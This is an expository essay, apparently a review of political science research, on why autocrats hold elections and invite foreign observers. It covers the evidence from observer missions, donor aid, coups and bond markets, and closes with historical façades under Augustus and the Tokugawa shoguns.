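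The first case was Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which President Robert Kocharian sought re-election and election-day fraud was blatant. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) sent 233 observers to the first round. Its staff gave each team a list of polling stations, chosen to spread the teams around the country without overlap. The staff did not draw the lists at random, but they had no data on how each neighborhood was likely to vote, so Hyde treats the assignment as effectively random.

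In the first round, Kocharian won an average of 54 percent of the vote at stations that observers did not visit and 48 percent at those they did. The gap of about 6 points shrinks only to 5.5 after allowing for his greater popularity near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region he came from. His official nationwide share was 49.48 percent, just short of the majority he needed to win outright, so the observers may well have forced the runoff. In the runoff, he did about 2 points worse at stations they visited that day and about 4 points worse at those they had visited in the first round, perhaps because officials there expected them back.

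Observers visited 70 percent of the polling stations in the capital but only 28 percent in one rural region. If Kocharian was really less popular in the city, that would explain some of the gap between visited and unvisited stations. But the stations observers visited in the second round had shown no unusual turnout or support for either main candidate in the first, which suggests that the lists of stations to visit did not favor one side.

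In Indonesia in 2004, Hyde was able to randomize where observers were sent, working with the Carter Center, which was observing the presidential runoff between the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, and Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono. The Center chose districts that its teams could reach safely, and Hyde picked villages at random within them. The analysis covers 1,822 villages, of which 414 were on the teams' lists. Observers visited 94 of those.

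Few people expected serious fraud, and Hyde had no firm prediction about which candidate the observers would help. The observers seem to have helped Megawati, who won about 6.5 percent more votes in the listed villages than in the others, or roughly 91 votes per village. After allowing for the many listed villages that observers never reached, Hyde estimates that a visit increased Megawati's vote by 32 percent. Yudhoyono's vote did not change significantly.

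Hyde's explanation is that some polling stations were closing early, before everyone had voted, and that officials who had seen observers were more likely to keep them open until the legal closing time. Megawati's supporters were less eager to vote, so longer hours helped her. This is plausible, and Megawati did tend to do better where turnout was higher, but Hyde came up with the explanation after seeing the result. Megawati lost anyway, with 39 percent, and left office.

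Observers reduced the vote for a cheating incumbent in Armenia but not for Megawati, an apparently honest incumbent in Indonesia. This fits the theory, but two elections are not many, and our only evidence that Megawati was willing to lose is that she did. Both studies measure what happened at polling stations on election day, so they cannot show what a ruler does when he plans around the observers.

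### Cheating where observers don't look

The easiest way to steal an election in front of observers used to be to let people vote freely and then change the totals. In 1985 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, told American congressmen on a television program shown in both countries, "You're all invited to come." For the election the following February, a Philippine citizens' group planned to record the count at every polling station. There were too many counts to add up quickly, so American advisers suggested using a random sample. Observers watch the count at the chosen stations and phone in the figures, which gives an estimate of the result within a known margin of error before the government announces anything. The method helped show that Marcos had lost, and then spread quickly.

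Observers improved in other ways too. By the mid-1990s many missions sent people months ahead to watch voters and candidates register, and some timed each side's television coverage. In the game, these changes raised both r and c(1). Hyde describes how rulers responded by cheating earlier and further from the ballot box, often by legal means.

In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, a new clause in the electoral law required candidates to prove that they and their parents were Ivorian. It kept Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister and the leading opposition candidate, out of the presidential elections of 1995 and 2000. After losing three presidential elections, Nicaragua's Daniel Ortega led a rule change that cut the share of the vote needed to win from 45 to 35 percent. He won in 2006 with 38 percent, and reputable observers endorsed the election.

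Some election-day fraud is also hard for observers to see. In a scheme that Russians call the caterpillar and others call the carousel, a vote buyer obtains a blank ballot and marks it. A voter smuggles it into the polling station, casts it, and brings out the blank ballot that officials handed over. The buyer pays the voter, marks the new ballot and gives it to the next person. Observers inside the polling station see nothing unusual, but the votes are no longer secret because the buyer can check that each one was cast as agreed.

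A ruler can also disguise cheating as incompetence. If the voter register is out of date in a way that favors the government, or the computers fail at a time that helps it, observers can rarely prove that anyone intended it.

A ruler who cheats in front of invited observers can still be condemned or lose. Before Côte d'Ivoire's 2000 election, the Supreme Court barred 14 of the 19 would-be candidates. The UN-coordinated observers withdrew and condemned General Robert Guei, who had led a coup there, and despite the exclusions he lost to one of the few opponents still allowed to run. If cheats had simply learned how to fool observers, critical reports would have become rarer as observation spread, but they did not.

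The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argue that observation can do harm, because rulers who can't stuff ballot boxes turn to controlling the courts and the media instead, which does more lasting damage to a country than a few days of fraud. Hyde accepts that some of these methods may be worse but notes that they are less certain to work. Hyde seems right about rulers who face real competition, since they can still lose. But a ruler who has already driven out his competitors gets a cleaner election that decides no more than it did before, which makes it a better façade.

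### Choosing the observers

A ruler can also invite observers who won't catch him, which in the game means he chooses r. If the observers never report fraud, he doesn't need to spend anything extra on hiding it, and his threshold in the example falls from 4.4 to about 1.1. That is lower than the honest ruler's threshold of 2, because the cheat is more likely to win. Inviting them helps him only if foreign governments believe their report.

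The OSCE had a reputation for criticizing elections in the former Soviet Union, so the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-dominated group of former Soviet republics, began sending its own observers, who praised elections that the OSCE condemned. In 2003 a private organization appeared in Russia with nearly the same name as the CIS's observation arm. It issued nearly identical reports but claimed to have no connection with the CIS. Hyde suspects that the aim was to cause confusion and to have both an intergovernmental body and a private one certify the same elections. Moldova's government thought so little of the CIS observers that it stopped a train carrying some of them at the border in 2004.

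Mugabe tried to control who observed Zimbabwe's elections. Friendly observers helped him dispute claims that the elections were unfair, but they didn't protect him from penalties. In 2000 he invited observers but kept changing the conditions. His government refused private organizations and British citizens, and it insisted that the EU's team include only EU nationals, which kept out its Kenyan and Nigerian members. Two African regional bodies declared the election free and fair, while the EU reported serious flaws. In 2002 he barred observers from six European countries, and the EU gave up on sending a mission and imposed sanctions. The Organization of African Unity approved the election, but parliamentarians from Zimbabwe's own region condemned it, and the Commonwealth suspended Zimbabwe for a year.

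Critics call such observers "zombie monitors." The National Endowment for Democracy's *How Dictators Use Zombie Election Monitors to Stay in Power* defines them as groups that look like established observers but ignore the accepted standards for free and fair elections. The Endowment is an American organization that funds democracy programs abroad, so it has a stake in the argument, but the examples are blatant. Foreign Policy's *Vote of the Living Dead* describes how such groups praised Azerbaijan's presidential election of October 2013, in which President Ilham Aliyev officially won 85 percent of the vote and his nearest rival 5.5 percent.

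Bush, Cottiero and Prather report in *Zombies Ahead* that the number of organizations doing high-quality election observation has leveled off while the number of low-quality ones keeps growing. They argue that a country is more likely to host low-quality observers if it has close ties to autocratic powers that promote them or belongs to a regional organization of autocracies. Morgenbesser's *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms* lists Cambodia, Egypt, Uganda and Venezuela among the countries where such groups have worked. Debre and Morgenbesser (2017) also study how autocratic regimes use election observation.

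Some genuine observers are lenient too, either because they are too small or inexperienced to spot well-hidden fraud or because they represent governments that have their own reasons for being polite. IGCC's *Not Free or Credible*, an article about elections in Chad and Benin, argues that African regional organizations rarely condemn incumbents who tilt elections with unfair laws and intimidation, because the leaders who run these organizations care more about the stability of ruling elites than about democracy. They save their criticism for rulers who cause trouble for neighboring countries or rig elections incompetently. In 2017, West African leaders used a bungled rigging attempt by Yahya Jammeh, the Gambia's erratic president, as a pretext to push him out.

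Zombie monitors can help a ruler who cheats even when Western governments know what they are, partly because a friendly verdict can cast doubt on a hostile one. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) finds that when observers disagree about an election, people become less sure both that anyone cheated and that observers are reliable. This helps a cheating ruler, who doesn't need to look honest as long as nobody can be certain he cheated, but it hurts an honest one by making his clean report less convincing.

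The observers' report may also be meant for people at home. *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper, argues that governments attack critical observers' competence and motives, or point to a friendlier verdict, to defend their legitimacy among their own citizens as well as their foreign benefits. In Zambia in 1991, after observers criticized Kenneth Kaunda's preparations for the election, his campaign took out a full-page newspaper advertisement accusing them of conspiring to overthrow him, but he lost the election.

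Praise from observers is more useful than an advertisement because it weakens the ruler's opponents. When foreigners have called an election fair, a losing party that complains of fraud sounds like a bad loser. Hyde considers this the worst outcome for an opposition. It helps explain why parties that expected observers to be fooled sometimes boycotted elections in the 1990s, giving up any chance of winning seats to make their complaint believable. A ruler might also want this praise at home even if foreigners gave him nothing else for inviting observers. Hyde notes that if citizens think better of him for inviting them, the sovereignty cost becomes a benefit, although she considers such cases unusual. In the example, an honest ruler would then invite observers even with A at zero, and so would a cheat if the benefit at home exceeded the 2 he loses by hiding the fraud. The ruler would still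 need observers whom his citizens trusted more than they trusted him.

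## What do rulers gain from donors and investors by holding elections?

Hyde's game represents the foreign reward as a variable, A, and nobody has estimated its total value. Researchers have studied its parts separately, and they have studied aid the most because governments publish figures for it.

### Donors

Kenya is the usual example of donors forcing a ruler to allow opposition parties. In 1982 its parliament added a clause to the constitution, section 2A, that made the ruling party the only legal one. By 1990 lawyers, clergymen and former ministers were demanding its repeal, and President Daniel arap Moi was jailing some of them. In mid-November 1991 police broke up an opposition rally in Nairobi and arrested its organizers. Kenya's donors met in Paris on 25 and 26 November and suspended new aid for six months, asking for economic reform, action against corruption and more political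 freedom. In early December Moi told a party conference that he wanted the ban on other parties lifted, and parliament repealed section 2A on 10 December.

Moi had resisted the same demand from Kenyans for nearly two years and gave way about a week after the donors met, so the donors very likely influenced him. He also chose the easiest of their demands to meet. Legalizing other parties took one vote in parliament, while a serious attack on corruption would have deprived his allies of income. In December 1992 he won re-election with little more than a third of the vote because the opposition had split among several candidates. Hyde lists that election among those that observers strongly criticized, but donors began restoring aid the following year.

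Donors were harder to satisfy in Haiti. The American military returned President Jean-Bertrand Aristide to office in 1994 after a coup, and the United States and Europe gave large amounts of aid on condition that he leave when his term ended. He left, but he engineered the victory of his chosen successor, René Préval, and reportedly went on ruling from behind the scenes. After rigged by-elections in 1997 and the closure of parliament in 1999, donors suspended most of their aid and made its return depend on clean legislative elections. The government postponed these four times and held them in May 2000, after a wave of murders of opposition leaders and candidates. That November Aristide won the presidency with 92 percent of the vote, as all the major opposition parties boycotted the race. Donors held their money back or gave it to private organizations, and released it only in 2004, after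 Aristide had left the country on an American military jet.

Togo's donors held out longer. General Gnassingbé Eyadéma had ruled since a coup in 1967, and in early 1993 the United States, France, Germany and other European donors stopped their aid because he would not allow a peaceful transition to democracy. He then agreed to a multiparty election but left only 45 days to prepare. The Carter Center and an American democracy organization, the National Democratic Institute, withdrew their observers before the vote. Observers from La Francophonie, the association of French-speaking countries, stayed and reported that nearly a third of polling stations were closed or did not exist, that another third opened but had no voters, and that turnout at the rest was 5 to 15 percent. Eyadéma held flawed elections again in 1998 and 2003, and aid did not resume. In 2006, after his death, the EU released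 40 million euros in return for reforms, and it resumed full cooperation only after Togo held a credible election in October 2007.

Togo's Eyadéma went without nearly all non-humanitarian aid for over a decade rather than risk a fair vote. He had reason to fear one. In 1991, under pressure at home and abroad, he had let a national conference meet, and it cut his powers and appointed a human rights lawyer as interim prime minister. Review of Democracy's *Voting for Togo’s Personalist Dictatorship* (2025) attributes his recovery to the army's loyalty and repression. Aid that depends on a fair election has little value to an incumbent who expects to lose one and can rely on his soldiers.

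Ethiopia in 2005 gives a rough idea of how much aid a ruler can lose over a bad election. At the start of that year, it received nearly a third of its budget from the United States and EU countries, and donors were discussing doubling their aid. Prime Minister Meles Zenawi invited more than 300 observers to the May election, and their first assessments were favorable. Then he banned demonstrations, his government announced a landslide before the official results were ready, and police killed protesters. Britain immediately froze more than $30 million, and by January 2006 donors had halted over $375 million in direct budget support, though they sent some of it through private organizations instead. Meles stayed in power. Ethiopia had become one of Africa's leading aid recipients even though he refused to invite observers in 2000, so donors seem to have punished the broken expectation more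 than the lack of democracy. This fits Hyde's prediction that a bad report should matter most when it comes as a surprise.

About 35 percent of observed elections between 1995 and 2005 received at least one negative report, which Hyde defines as one that seriously questions the winner or the legitimacy of the process. Hyde also examined whether such reports change a country's reputation, using annual scores of how democratic each country is. On the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, inviting observers is associated with a gain of 1.7 points and a negative report with a loss of about 0.9. A ruler who invites observers and gets condemned is still about 0.8 points better off than one who holds an election without them. On Freedom House's seven-point scales, the gain is 0.4 points and the loss is 0.5, which leaves the condemned ruler slightly worse off. Polity and Freedom House both use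 observers' reports when they assign scores, so some of this relationship comes from how the scores are made.

### Aid across many countries

Kenya, Haiti, Togo and Ethiopia are famous partly because donors acted there, so they may not be typical. Studies of many countries avoid that problem but have to separate the effect of aid from the reasons donors gave it.

Thad Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalyzed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. More aid went with slightly more democracy over the whole period, but when Dunning split the period, the relationship appeared only in the later years, as the Cold War ended. He argues that Western donors who needed African allies against the Soviet Union could not credibly threaten to leave them, and that the threat became credible once the Soviet Union was gone. Even then, the effect was small.

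*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) finds a similar break in data from 1973 to 2010. Aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War but not, on average, afterwards. Autocracies of special strategic importance could still use aid to block change, as in the earlier example of Egypt, which could reject observers and keep its American money. *The Amplification Effect*, which covers 124 countries from 1960 to 2009, instead finds that aid makes democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. Thirty of those fifty years fall in the Cold War, so an average over the whole period could easily hide a later change.

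The average also hides differences among dictators. *How Foreign Aid Can Foster Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Wright 2009) points out that the promise of more aid after a fair election is worth something only to a leader who expects to win one. Wright tested this with 190 authoritarian regimes in 101 countries from 1960 to 2002, grouped by the size of their "distributional coalition", the people whose support the ruler buys with public money and jobs. Dictators with large coalitions, who had a good chance of winning fairly, tended to respond to aid by democratizing. Aid helped those with the smallest coalitions stay in power. Hyde's formula contains the same idea, because the ruler collects A only if he wins.

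Dietrich and Wright's *Foreign Aid Allocation Tactics and Democratic Change in Africa* comes closest to measuring what donors achieve with their aid. It covers Africa from 1989 to 2008 and uses an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much aid a country gets but should not affect its politics in any other way. Economic aid made countries more likely to move to multiparty politics. Aid meant specifically for democracy, such as support for election bodies, made multiparty systems less likely to collapse and reduced electoral misconduct. Neither kind of aid had much effect on how many votes the opposition got. Aid therefore helped bring about elections and make them cleaner without making incumbents more likely to lose, which is close to the best outcome for a ruler who wants to look democratic and stay in power.

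### Elections after coups

Coups give a clearer test, because a general who has just seized power has to decide fairly quickly whether to hold an election. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2013) found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers and that most later ones led to competitive elections. The detailed figures here come from an earlier version of the study, *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), which counts an election as competitive if it allows an opposition, more than one party and a contest for the leader's own office.

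| | 1960–1990 | 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 167 | 43 |
| Competitive election within five years | 25% | 74% |
| Sitting leader replaced at the election | 62% | 51% |
| Coup leader out of power after the election | 78% | 76% |

Something other than aid could have produced this change, so Goemans and Marinov use the Soviet collapse as a test. It changed what Western governments demanded of coup leaders, for reasons unrelated to the coup leaders. If donors' demands explain the new elections, dependence on Western aid should bring elections sooner after 1991 and make no difference before, and Goemans and Marinov found both. After 1991, a country's chance of holding a competitive election in any given year after a coup was 12 percent with very low dependence on aid and 30 percent with very high dependence.

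The real gap is probably smaller, because the 12 percent is for a country two standard deviations below the average, and on the figures for the whole sample such a country would receive a negative amount of aid. A more serious problem is that countries with faster economic growth also held elections sooner after 1991. If rulers held elections because they were short of money, growth should have let them put elections off. Goemans and Marinov call this puzzling and leave it for further research.

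There is also direct evidence that donors carried out their threats. Before 1991, a coup made no difference on average to a country's aid. After 1991, Western aid fell by 20 percent following a coup, and countries that held elections were in a much better position to get it back. Major Daouda Malam Wanké seized power in Niger in 1999, when foreign aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget. He quickly promised the EU an election and asked for money. After another coup there in 2010, General Salou Djibo also held an election, though he first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters (Goemans 2014, *A coup for democracy?*).

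The evidence on whether these elections were façades is mixed. The coup leader was out of power after three-quarters of them, and observers found no serious fraud in 82 percent of the 39 they judged after the Cold War. But according to a 2016 article on Oxford University Press's blog, elections after coups are often for show, rigged so that the rulers can't lose, and most countries that had a coup after 1991 ended up with some form of autocracy. The two claims are compatible, because a general can leave office after an election he arranged and his successor can rule as he did.

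Recent coup leaders have been less willing to leave. Chad's Mahamat Déby won the presidency in May 2024 with 61 percent of the vote, and General Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema won Gabon's presidency in April 2025 with more than 90 percent, twenty months after his coup. Thurston, in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?*, considers this the most appealing model for a coup leader who wants to stay, because it legitimates his rule abroad and settles doubts at home about his future. The Loop's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* adds that a court ruling confirming the result gives foreign governments and international organizations a familiar legal form to work with, even if the judges considered only procedure. According to CSIS's *Cementing Junta Rule*, Mali and Burkina Faso have been less inclined to plan elections. The finding that aid brings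 elections after coups still fits some countries, but the elections do not remove the coup leader as they used to.

### Investors

Governments that give aid may care about democracy for its own sake, while private lenders mostly care about getting their money back. The claim that private lenders still lend more readily to democracies is called the "democratic advantage". Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that people will lend to a state on better terms if they can punish its leaders for not repaying. A prime minister who answers to a parliament in which bondholders are represented cannot cancel debts as easily as a king who can do so on his own authority, so lenders have more reason to trust the prime minister's promise to repay.

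A sham election gives bondholders no such power, so under this theory a ruler gains nothing from holding one. The theory is doubtful even for real elections in poorer countries, because it assumes that lenders live in the country and have a say in its politics. Kalyanpur notes in a review of the research that this assumption became a problem when scholars turned from European history to developing economies, whose creditors are often foreigners.

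*Sovereign Bonds and the “Democratic Advantage”* (Archer, Biglaiser and DeRouen, 2007) provided the first modern evidence on whether democracies get better credit ratings. It examined the ratings that the three main agencies gave to the bonds of fifty developing countries between 1987 and 2003. Trade, inflation, growth and past defaults strongly affected the ratings, but democracy hardly mattered. Raters interviewed for the study struggled to name any political criterion that influenced them.

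Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, reply that this compares the wrong countries. A government usually asks for a rating only if it expects a decent one. The autocracies that lenders would have treated worst never applied, so their bad grades do not pull down the average. Over the same years, 67 percent of the yearly observations of democracies had a rating, compared with only 17 percent for autocracies. The autocracies that did get rated tended to have special strengths:

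- They included oil-rich kingdoms such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, large or fast-growing economies such as China and Singapore, and friends of the West such as Egypt.
- Their inflation averaged about 8 percent, against 28 percent in the rated democracies.
- Natural resources made up 36 percent of their exports, against 16 percent.

Beaulieu and her colleagues estimate together which countries enter the bond market and what ratings they get. Economists use a similar method for wages, which they can observe only for people who decided to take a job. By this method, democracies have better access to credit than comparable autocracies and, once in the market, better ratings. Beaulieu and her colleagues consider access more important, because a country that pays a high interest rate is still better off than one that nobody will lend to.

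They treat a country's wealth as partly a result of its political institutions, and so credit democracy with some of the benefit of being rich. That choice is open to dispute, and someone who thinks democracy does little for growth will see a smaller advantage.

They count a country as democratic only if it has an elected leader, an elected legislature, more than one party, and an incumbent party that at some point loses an election and gives up office. A ruler who holds multiparty elections and never loses one counts as an autocrat. The large gap in access to credit is therefore between governments that can lose elections and governments that can't, and it does not show that holding elections helps a ruler who never loses them to borrow. China and Saudi Arabia got credit ratings even though both are closed regimes.

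Biglaiser and Staats (2012), in *Finding the “Democratic Advantage” in Sovereign Bond Ratings*, looked instead at legal safeguards in up to 36 developing countries from 1996 to 2006. They found that strong and independent courts, protection of property and the rule of law improve bond ratings. These safeguards are more common in democracies, but other governments can have them too. On this account, lenders reward things that help them get repaid, whether or not a country holds elections.

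In Hyde's figures, a country's political risk rating also improves only slightly when it invites election observers. On a 0-to-100 index sold to foreign investors, the gain is about one point, or only 0.4 if the rich democracies are left out. A negative report has no detectable effect on the rating. Companies that build factories or mines abroad have even less reason to prefer democracies. Beaulieu and her colleagues note that a democracy may be less likely to break its promises to an investor, but an autocracy can more easily push aside people who stand in the way of a project.

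Borrowing has also become easier since the years most of these studies cover. An index of emerging-market government bonds cited by Cormier (2022) covered 14 countries in 1992 and more than 70 in 2019. *The Other China Shock* (Ahuja, Mosley and Rosendorff 2026) summarizes recent work showing that democracy helps developing countries sell bonds when money is scarce worldwide but makes no difference when it is plentiful. It also examines Chinese lending, using data on 148 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2021.

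China may favor some governments for political reasons, so Ahuja and colleagues isolate the part of its lending that was driven by conditions inside China. When China's foreign reserves or steel output rose, its banks had more to lend and its firms built more abroad, and the extra lending tended to go to countries that had received Chinese projects before. More Chinese finance led governments to sell fewer bonds and reduced the penalty that bond buyers imposed on autocracies. Some multilateral lenders help autocrats more directly. *International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience* (Cottiero and Schneider 2024) finds that development lenders dominated by authoritarian states send a disproportionate share of their money to authoritarian governments in serious trouble. A ruler who can borrow from these lenders has less need to look democratic to anyone else.

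### Foreign publics

Rulers may also hope that people abroad will think better of them and let their governments be generous to them. The best evidence on this concerns women in parliament rather than elections. Dozens of countries have adopted gender quotas, which reserve a share of seats or candidacies for women, and Hyde asks why electoral autocracies are among them. Rwanda, whose president, Paul Kagame, officially won 99 percent of the vote in 2024, has one of the best-known quotas, and women hold more than 60 percent of the seats in its lower house.

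In *Gender Quotas and International Reputation* (2021), Sarah Bush and Pär Zetterberg tested whether bringing more women into parliament improves an autocracy's image abroad. They ran survey experiments in the United States and Sweden, two major aid donors, in which people read descriptions of an undemocratic country that varied randomly in how it treated women's representation. Respondents saw the country as more democratic and more deserving of aid when it had brought more women into parliament.

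This is the cleanest experiment in the debate, and it shows that an institution can improve a ruler's reputation without threatening his power, since a quota changes who sits in parliament without giving parliament any more say. But respondents were told about the reform, while most Americans will never hear about the composition of a foreign parliament. They also don't set aid budgets. The experiment could not test whether the officials who do would react the same way, or whether they notice public opinion on this subject at all.

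Aid is the best-supported reward. The coup study is the strongest evidence for it, because the effect appears only after donors began to insist on elections. This reward applies to governments that badly need the money and are not too important to punish. The evidence is weakest for investors. Lenders seem to favor countries where governments can lose office and courts can rule against them, but no study here shows that lenders reward an election the ruler is certain to win.

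## Do rulers keep façades when no foreigner asks for them?

If façades are mainly for foreigners, rulers should rarely have kept them when foreigners offered little in return. The 35 regimes that Levitsky and Way studied are no test of this, because all of them held elections when Western governments wanted elections held. Earlier decades are a better test, and so are rulers who lived long before anyone tied aid to elections.

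### Before 1989

Seeberg's *Authoritarianism and Elections during the Third Wave* (2013) traces national elections in nearly every country from 1978 to 2008. Seeberg counts a regime as authoritarian if there was no real doubt about who would hold power after the vote, so the authoritarian elections in these data are closer to pure façades than those of competitive authoritarian regimes.

In 1978, 65 percent of autocracies held elections. Only 16 percent let parties outside the ruling front compete, so about half of all autocracies held elections limited to one party or approved independents. The multiparty share rose by one percentage point over the next eleven years and by 31 points between 1989 and 2000. The share that held elections of any kind did not rise in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War seems to have changed the kind of elections autocrats held more than whether they held them.

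The practice is also much older than foreign aid. In *Research Interests*, a summary of his published work, Miller describes a study of autocratic elections since 1815 that finds they have been common for centuries. Before 1940, countries nearly always had real competition among a few voters first and let many people vote later. Modern autocracies usually do the reverse, letting nearly everyone vote but offering little real choice.

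In Seeberg's data for the years before 1990, elections appear in 82 percent of the yearly observations of civilian autocracies, compared with 62 percent for military regimes and 31 percent for monarchies. Seeberg argues that a king has a royal family to govern through and a dynasty to justify his rule, and a general has an army. A civilian dictator has to build an organization and usually claims to act for the people, so elections are more useful to him. The gap was already wide before Western pressure became strong, which favors this domestic explanation over the possibility that the gap arose because oil-rich monarchies could resist that pressure more easily. There were few monarchies, so a change in one country could shift their figure a lot.

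Many autocrats did not choose to start holding elections. Malaysia's ruling party, for example, inherited them from the British. It could have abandoned them when it closed parliament in 1969 after ethnic violence and a disappointing election result, but it later restored them, so it must have had some reason to keep them other than inheritance.

Foreign governments also influenced elections during the Cold War. Ferdinand Marcos brought back Philippine elections in 1978 partly to legitimize his rule and partly because the United States pressed him to. East Germany held the same kind of elections as its patron, the Soviet Union. But one-party elections were a poor way to impress the West. Hyde points out that foreigners don't expect a government to invite observers to an election that nobody can contest. About half of the world's autocracies still held such elections in 1978.

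### Why closed regimes let other parties run

Michael Miller tested foreign and domestic causes together. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017) covers autocracies that did not allow multiparty elections, from 1946 to 2010. In any given year, such a regime could stay closed, allow several parties while keeping control, or become a democracy. The statistical model estimates the chances of all three at once, which lets Miller check whether the same factors lead rulers to controlled elections and to democracy.

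Rulers mostly don't keep façades when no foreigner asks for them. Regimes that depended on democracies for trade, alliances, aid and membership of international organizations were more likely to adopt controlled multiparty elections. So were poor and unequal countries, where Miller argues that voters are easier to control. Democracy came mainly when the regime was weak, and foreign ties and poverty were poor predictors of it. On this account, an autocrat under foreign pressure weighs the benefits of holding an election against the difficulty of controlling it.

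By the coefficients in Miller's *Online Appendix*, a country whose share of trade with democracies was one standard deviation above average had about twice the average country's odds of adopting multiparty elections instead of staying closed. A country one standard deviation poorer than average had odds about 70 percent higher than the average country's. The appendix also fits the model to a random 90 percent of the data and tests its predictions on the rest, repeating this 2,000 times. The measures of trade and of shared organizations improved the predictions most, and income helped too.

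In most versions of the model, the odds of adopting multiparty elections were also at least three times as high for regimes with a ruling party as for those without one. They were only about twice as high when the model used information from five years earlier, so some rulers may have built or strengthened parties because they were already planning an election.

As with the 35 regimes, foreign pressure and trouble at home grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In the model, the odds of a switch to multiparty elections were nearly five times as high after the Cold War, even after allowing for income, recent coups and how nearby countries were governed. But that estimate combines the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Later years don't help much. *Perfect Dictatorship*, a study of electoral autocracies, finds that virtually all new autocracies since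 1989 have been electoral, which leaves few others to compare them with.

Miller's comparison of the two periods avoids some of these problems. Trade with democracies made a switch more likely both during and after the Cold War, and the effect did not differ significantly between the periods. The total amount of aid mattered mainly after 1989, which fits the evidence on coups. Military alliances with democracies and shared membership of international organizations favored multiparty elections during the Cold War, but their estimated effects were negative afterwards, when a simple account of Western pressure would predict stronger positive effects. Poverty made a clear difference only after 1989. One explanation is that when most rulers faced demands for elections, those whose voters were cheap to control were more willing to agree.

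Foreign leverage helps explain why regimes let other parties onto the ballot, both before and after 1989. But many of the regimes Miller classes as "closed" already held one-party elections, so the study offers little evidence about why they wanted people to vote at all.

### What a vote can do at home

Rulers can use elections to hold the elite together, gather information, show strength and claim legitimacy. Mexico's ruling party used elections to rotate the presidency, so ambitious politicians could wait for their turn instead of fighting for it. A ruler can learn from the results which districts are unhappy and which local officials are failing. A huge majority discourages allies from joining the opposition. A ruler who says he acts for the people can point to their votes.

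The best-supported domestic reason for holding elections is that they give rulers information. Miller compared election results with later budgets and found that after a bad result for the ruling party, spending on education and welfare tended to rise and military spending to fall. Nothing similar happened before elections, so this does not look like simple vote-buying. The rulers seem to have learned from the results that people were unhappy and spent money to calm them down.

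Holding elections is also very risky for dictators in the short run but can prolong their regimes in the longer run, according to a study of 389 elections in 259 dictatorships summarized in The Monkey Cage's *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (2017). The study, *Autocratic Elections*, argues that elections give regimes better means of repressing opponents and buying them off. Mass protests over the 1986 election forced Marcos out before he could benefit.

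### Augustus and the senators

Octavian had won Rome's civil wars by 30 BC, and in 27 BC he told the senate that he was giving the state back. The senators, the wealthy landowners who had run the republic, responded by giving him the name Augustus and a ten-year command over the provinces that held most of the legions. Citizens still elected consuls every year, and the senate still appointed governors to the quieter provinces. In 23 BC he stopped holding one of the two consulships, which opened it to other senators. In exchange he took the powers of a tribune, an official who could propose and veto laws, and a military command that overrode those of other governors. In his account of his career, he claimed that he had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office, only more influence.

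Augustus's main audience was the senate. His adoptive father, Julius Caesar, had become dictator for life early in 44 BC, and a group of senators stabbed him to death about a month later. Augustus needed men of that class to command armies and govern provinces, and they wanted the careers their fathers had had. He didn't trust them completely, so he put Egypt, which supplied much of Rome's grain, under a governor of lower rank and forbade senators to go there without his permission.

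Augustus needed to look like a citizen in Rome, but foreigners had no reason to care whether Rome had consuls. Parthia, the only neighboring power that could match Rome, had a king. Egyptian priests carved Augustus on temple walls as a pharaoh, and the Greeks of Asia Minor built him a temple.

Augustus made some real concessions to keep up the façade, giving senators provinces to run and honors to compete for. The façade also led to unrest. In 22 BC, during a food shortage, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. He refused the office. Twice in the next few years voters held a consulship open for him, and rioting followed. Many poorer Romans would apparently have been happy with an open monarch, so Augustus was keeping up the appearance of a republic against the wishes of much of the public.

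In return, most senators served Augustus, and he died in his bed in AD 14. The front was only part of the reason. He and his allies had also had hundreds of opponents killed in 43 BC, and he paid the soldiers. Even so, some senators plotted against him. The front did not fool everyone, either. The historian Tacitus, himself a senator, wrote about a century later that the officials' titles had stayed the same while the old Rome had gone. He also reports that in the year Augustus died, his successor Tiberius moved the election of officials from the citizens to the senate, and that the people only grumbled. The part of the front that served ordinary voters disappeared quickly once a ruler decided he didn't need it, while the senate went on meeting for centuries.

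### The shogun and the emperor

Japan kept an old authority in place while somebody else governed, though this façade was not democratic, since nobody voted. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, and in 1603 the emperor in Kyoto appointed him shogun, or military ruler. His family governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1867, always keeping an emperor on the throne but leaving him very little to do. Under a code of 1615, the emperor was to devote himself to learning. When Emperor Go-Mizunoo granted high honors to Buddhist priests without asking the shogunate, it cancelled them, and he abdicated in 1629.

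In Tokugawa Japan, the audience was the roughly 260 lords who had their own land, taxes and soldiers. Ieyasu was the strongest of them, and the emperor's appointment also made him their legal superior. The shogunate controlled which lords got titles from the court, so it could reward them with something they valued at almost no expense to itself. For much of the period, the shoguns justified their rule at least as much by their victory and the peace it brought as by the emperor's appointment. The explicit theory that the emperor had delegated the government to them became important only in the late eighteenth century.

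For a long time, this façade cost the shoguns little. By the early eighteenth century, the imperial court's lands produced about 30,000 koku of rice (a koku was roughly what one person ate in a year), while the shogun's own lands produced about four million.

Foreigners had almost no part in the shogunate's keeping an emperor. By 1641 it had forbidden Japanese people to travel abroad and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. It still dealt with Chinese merchants and Korean embassies, but none of them asked it to keep an emperor. Americans knew so little about the arrangement that President Millard Fillmore addressed a letter, delivered in 1853, to "the Emperor of Japan" when he meant the shogun.

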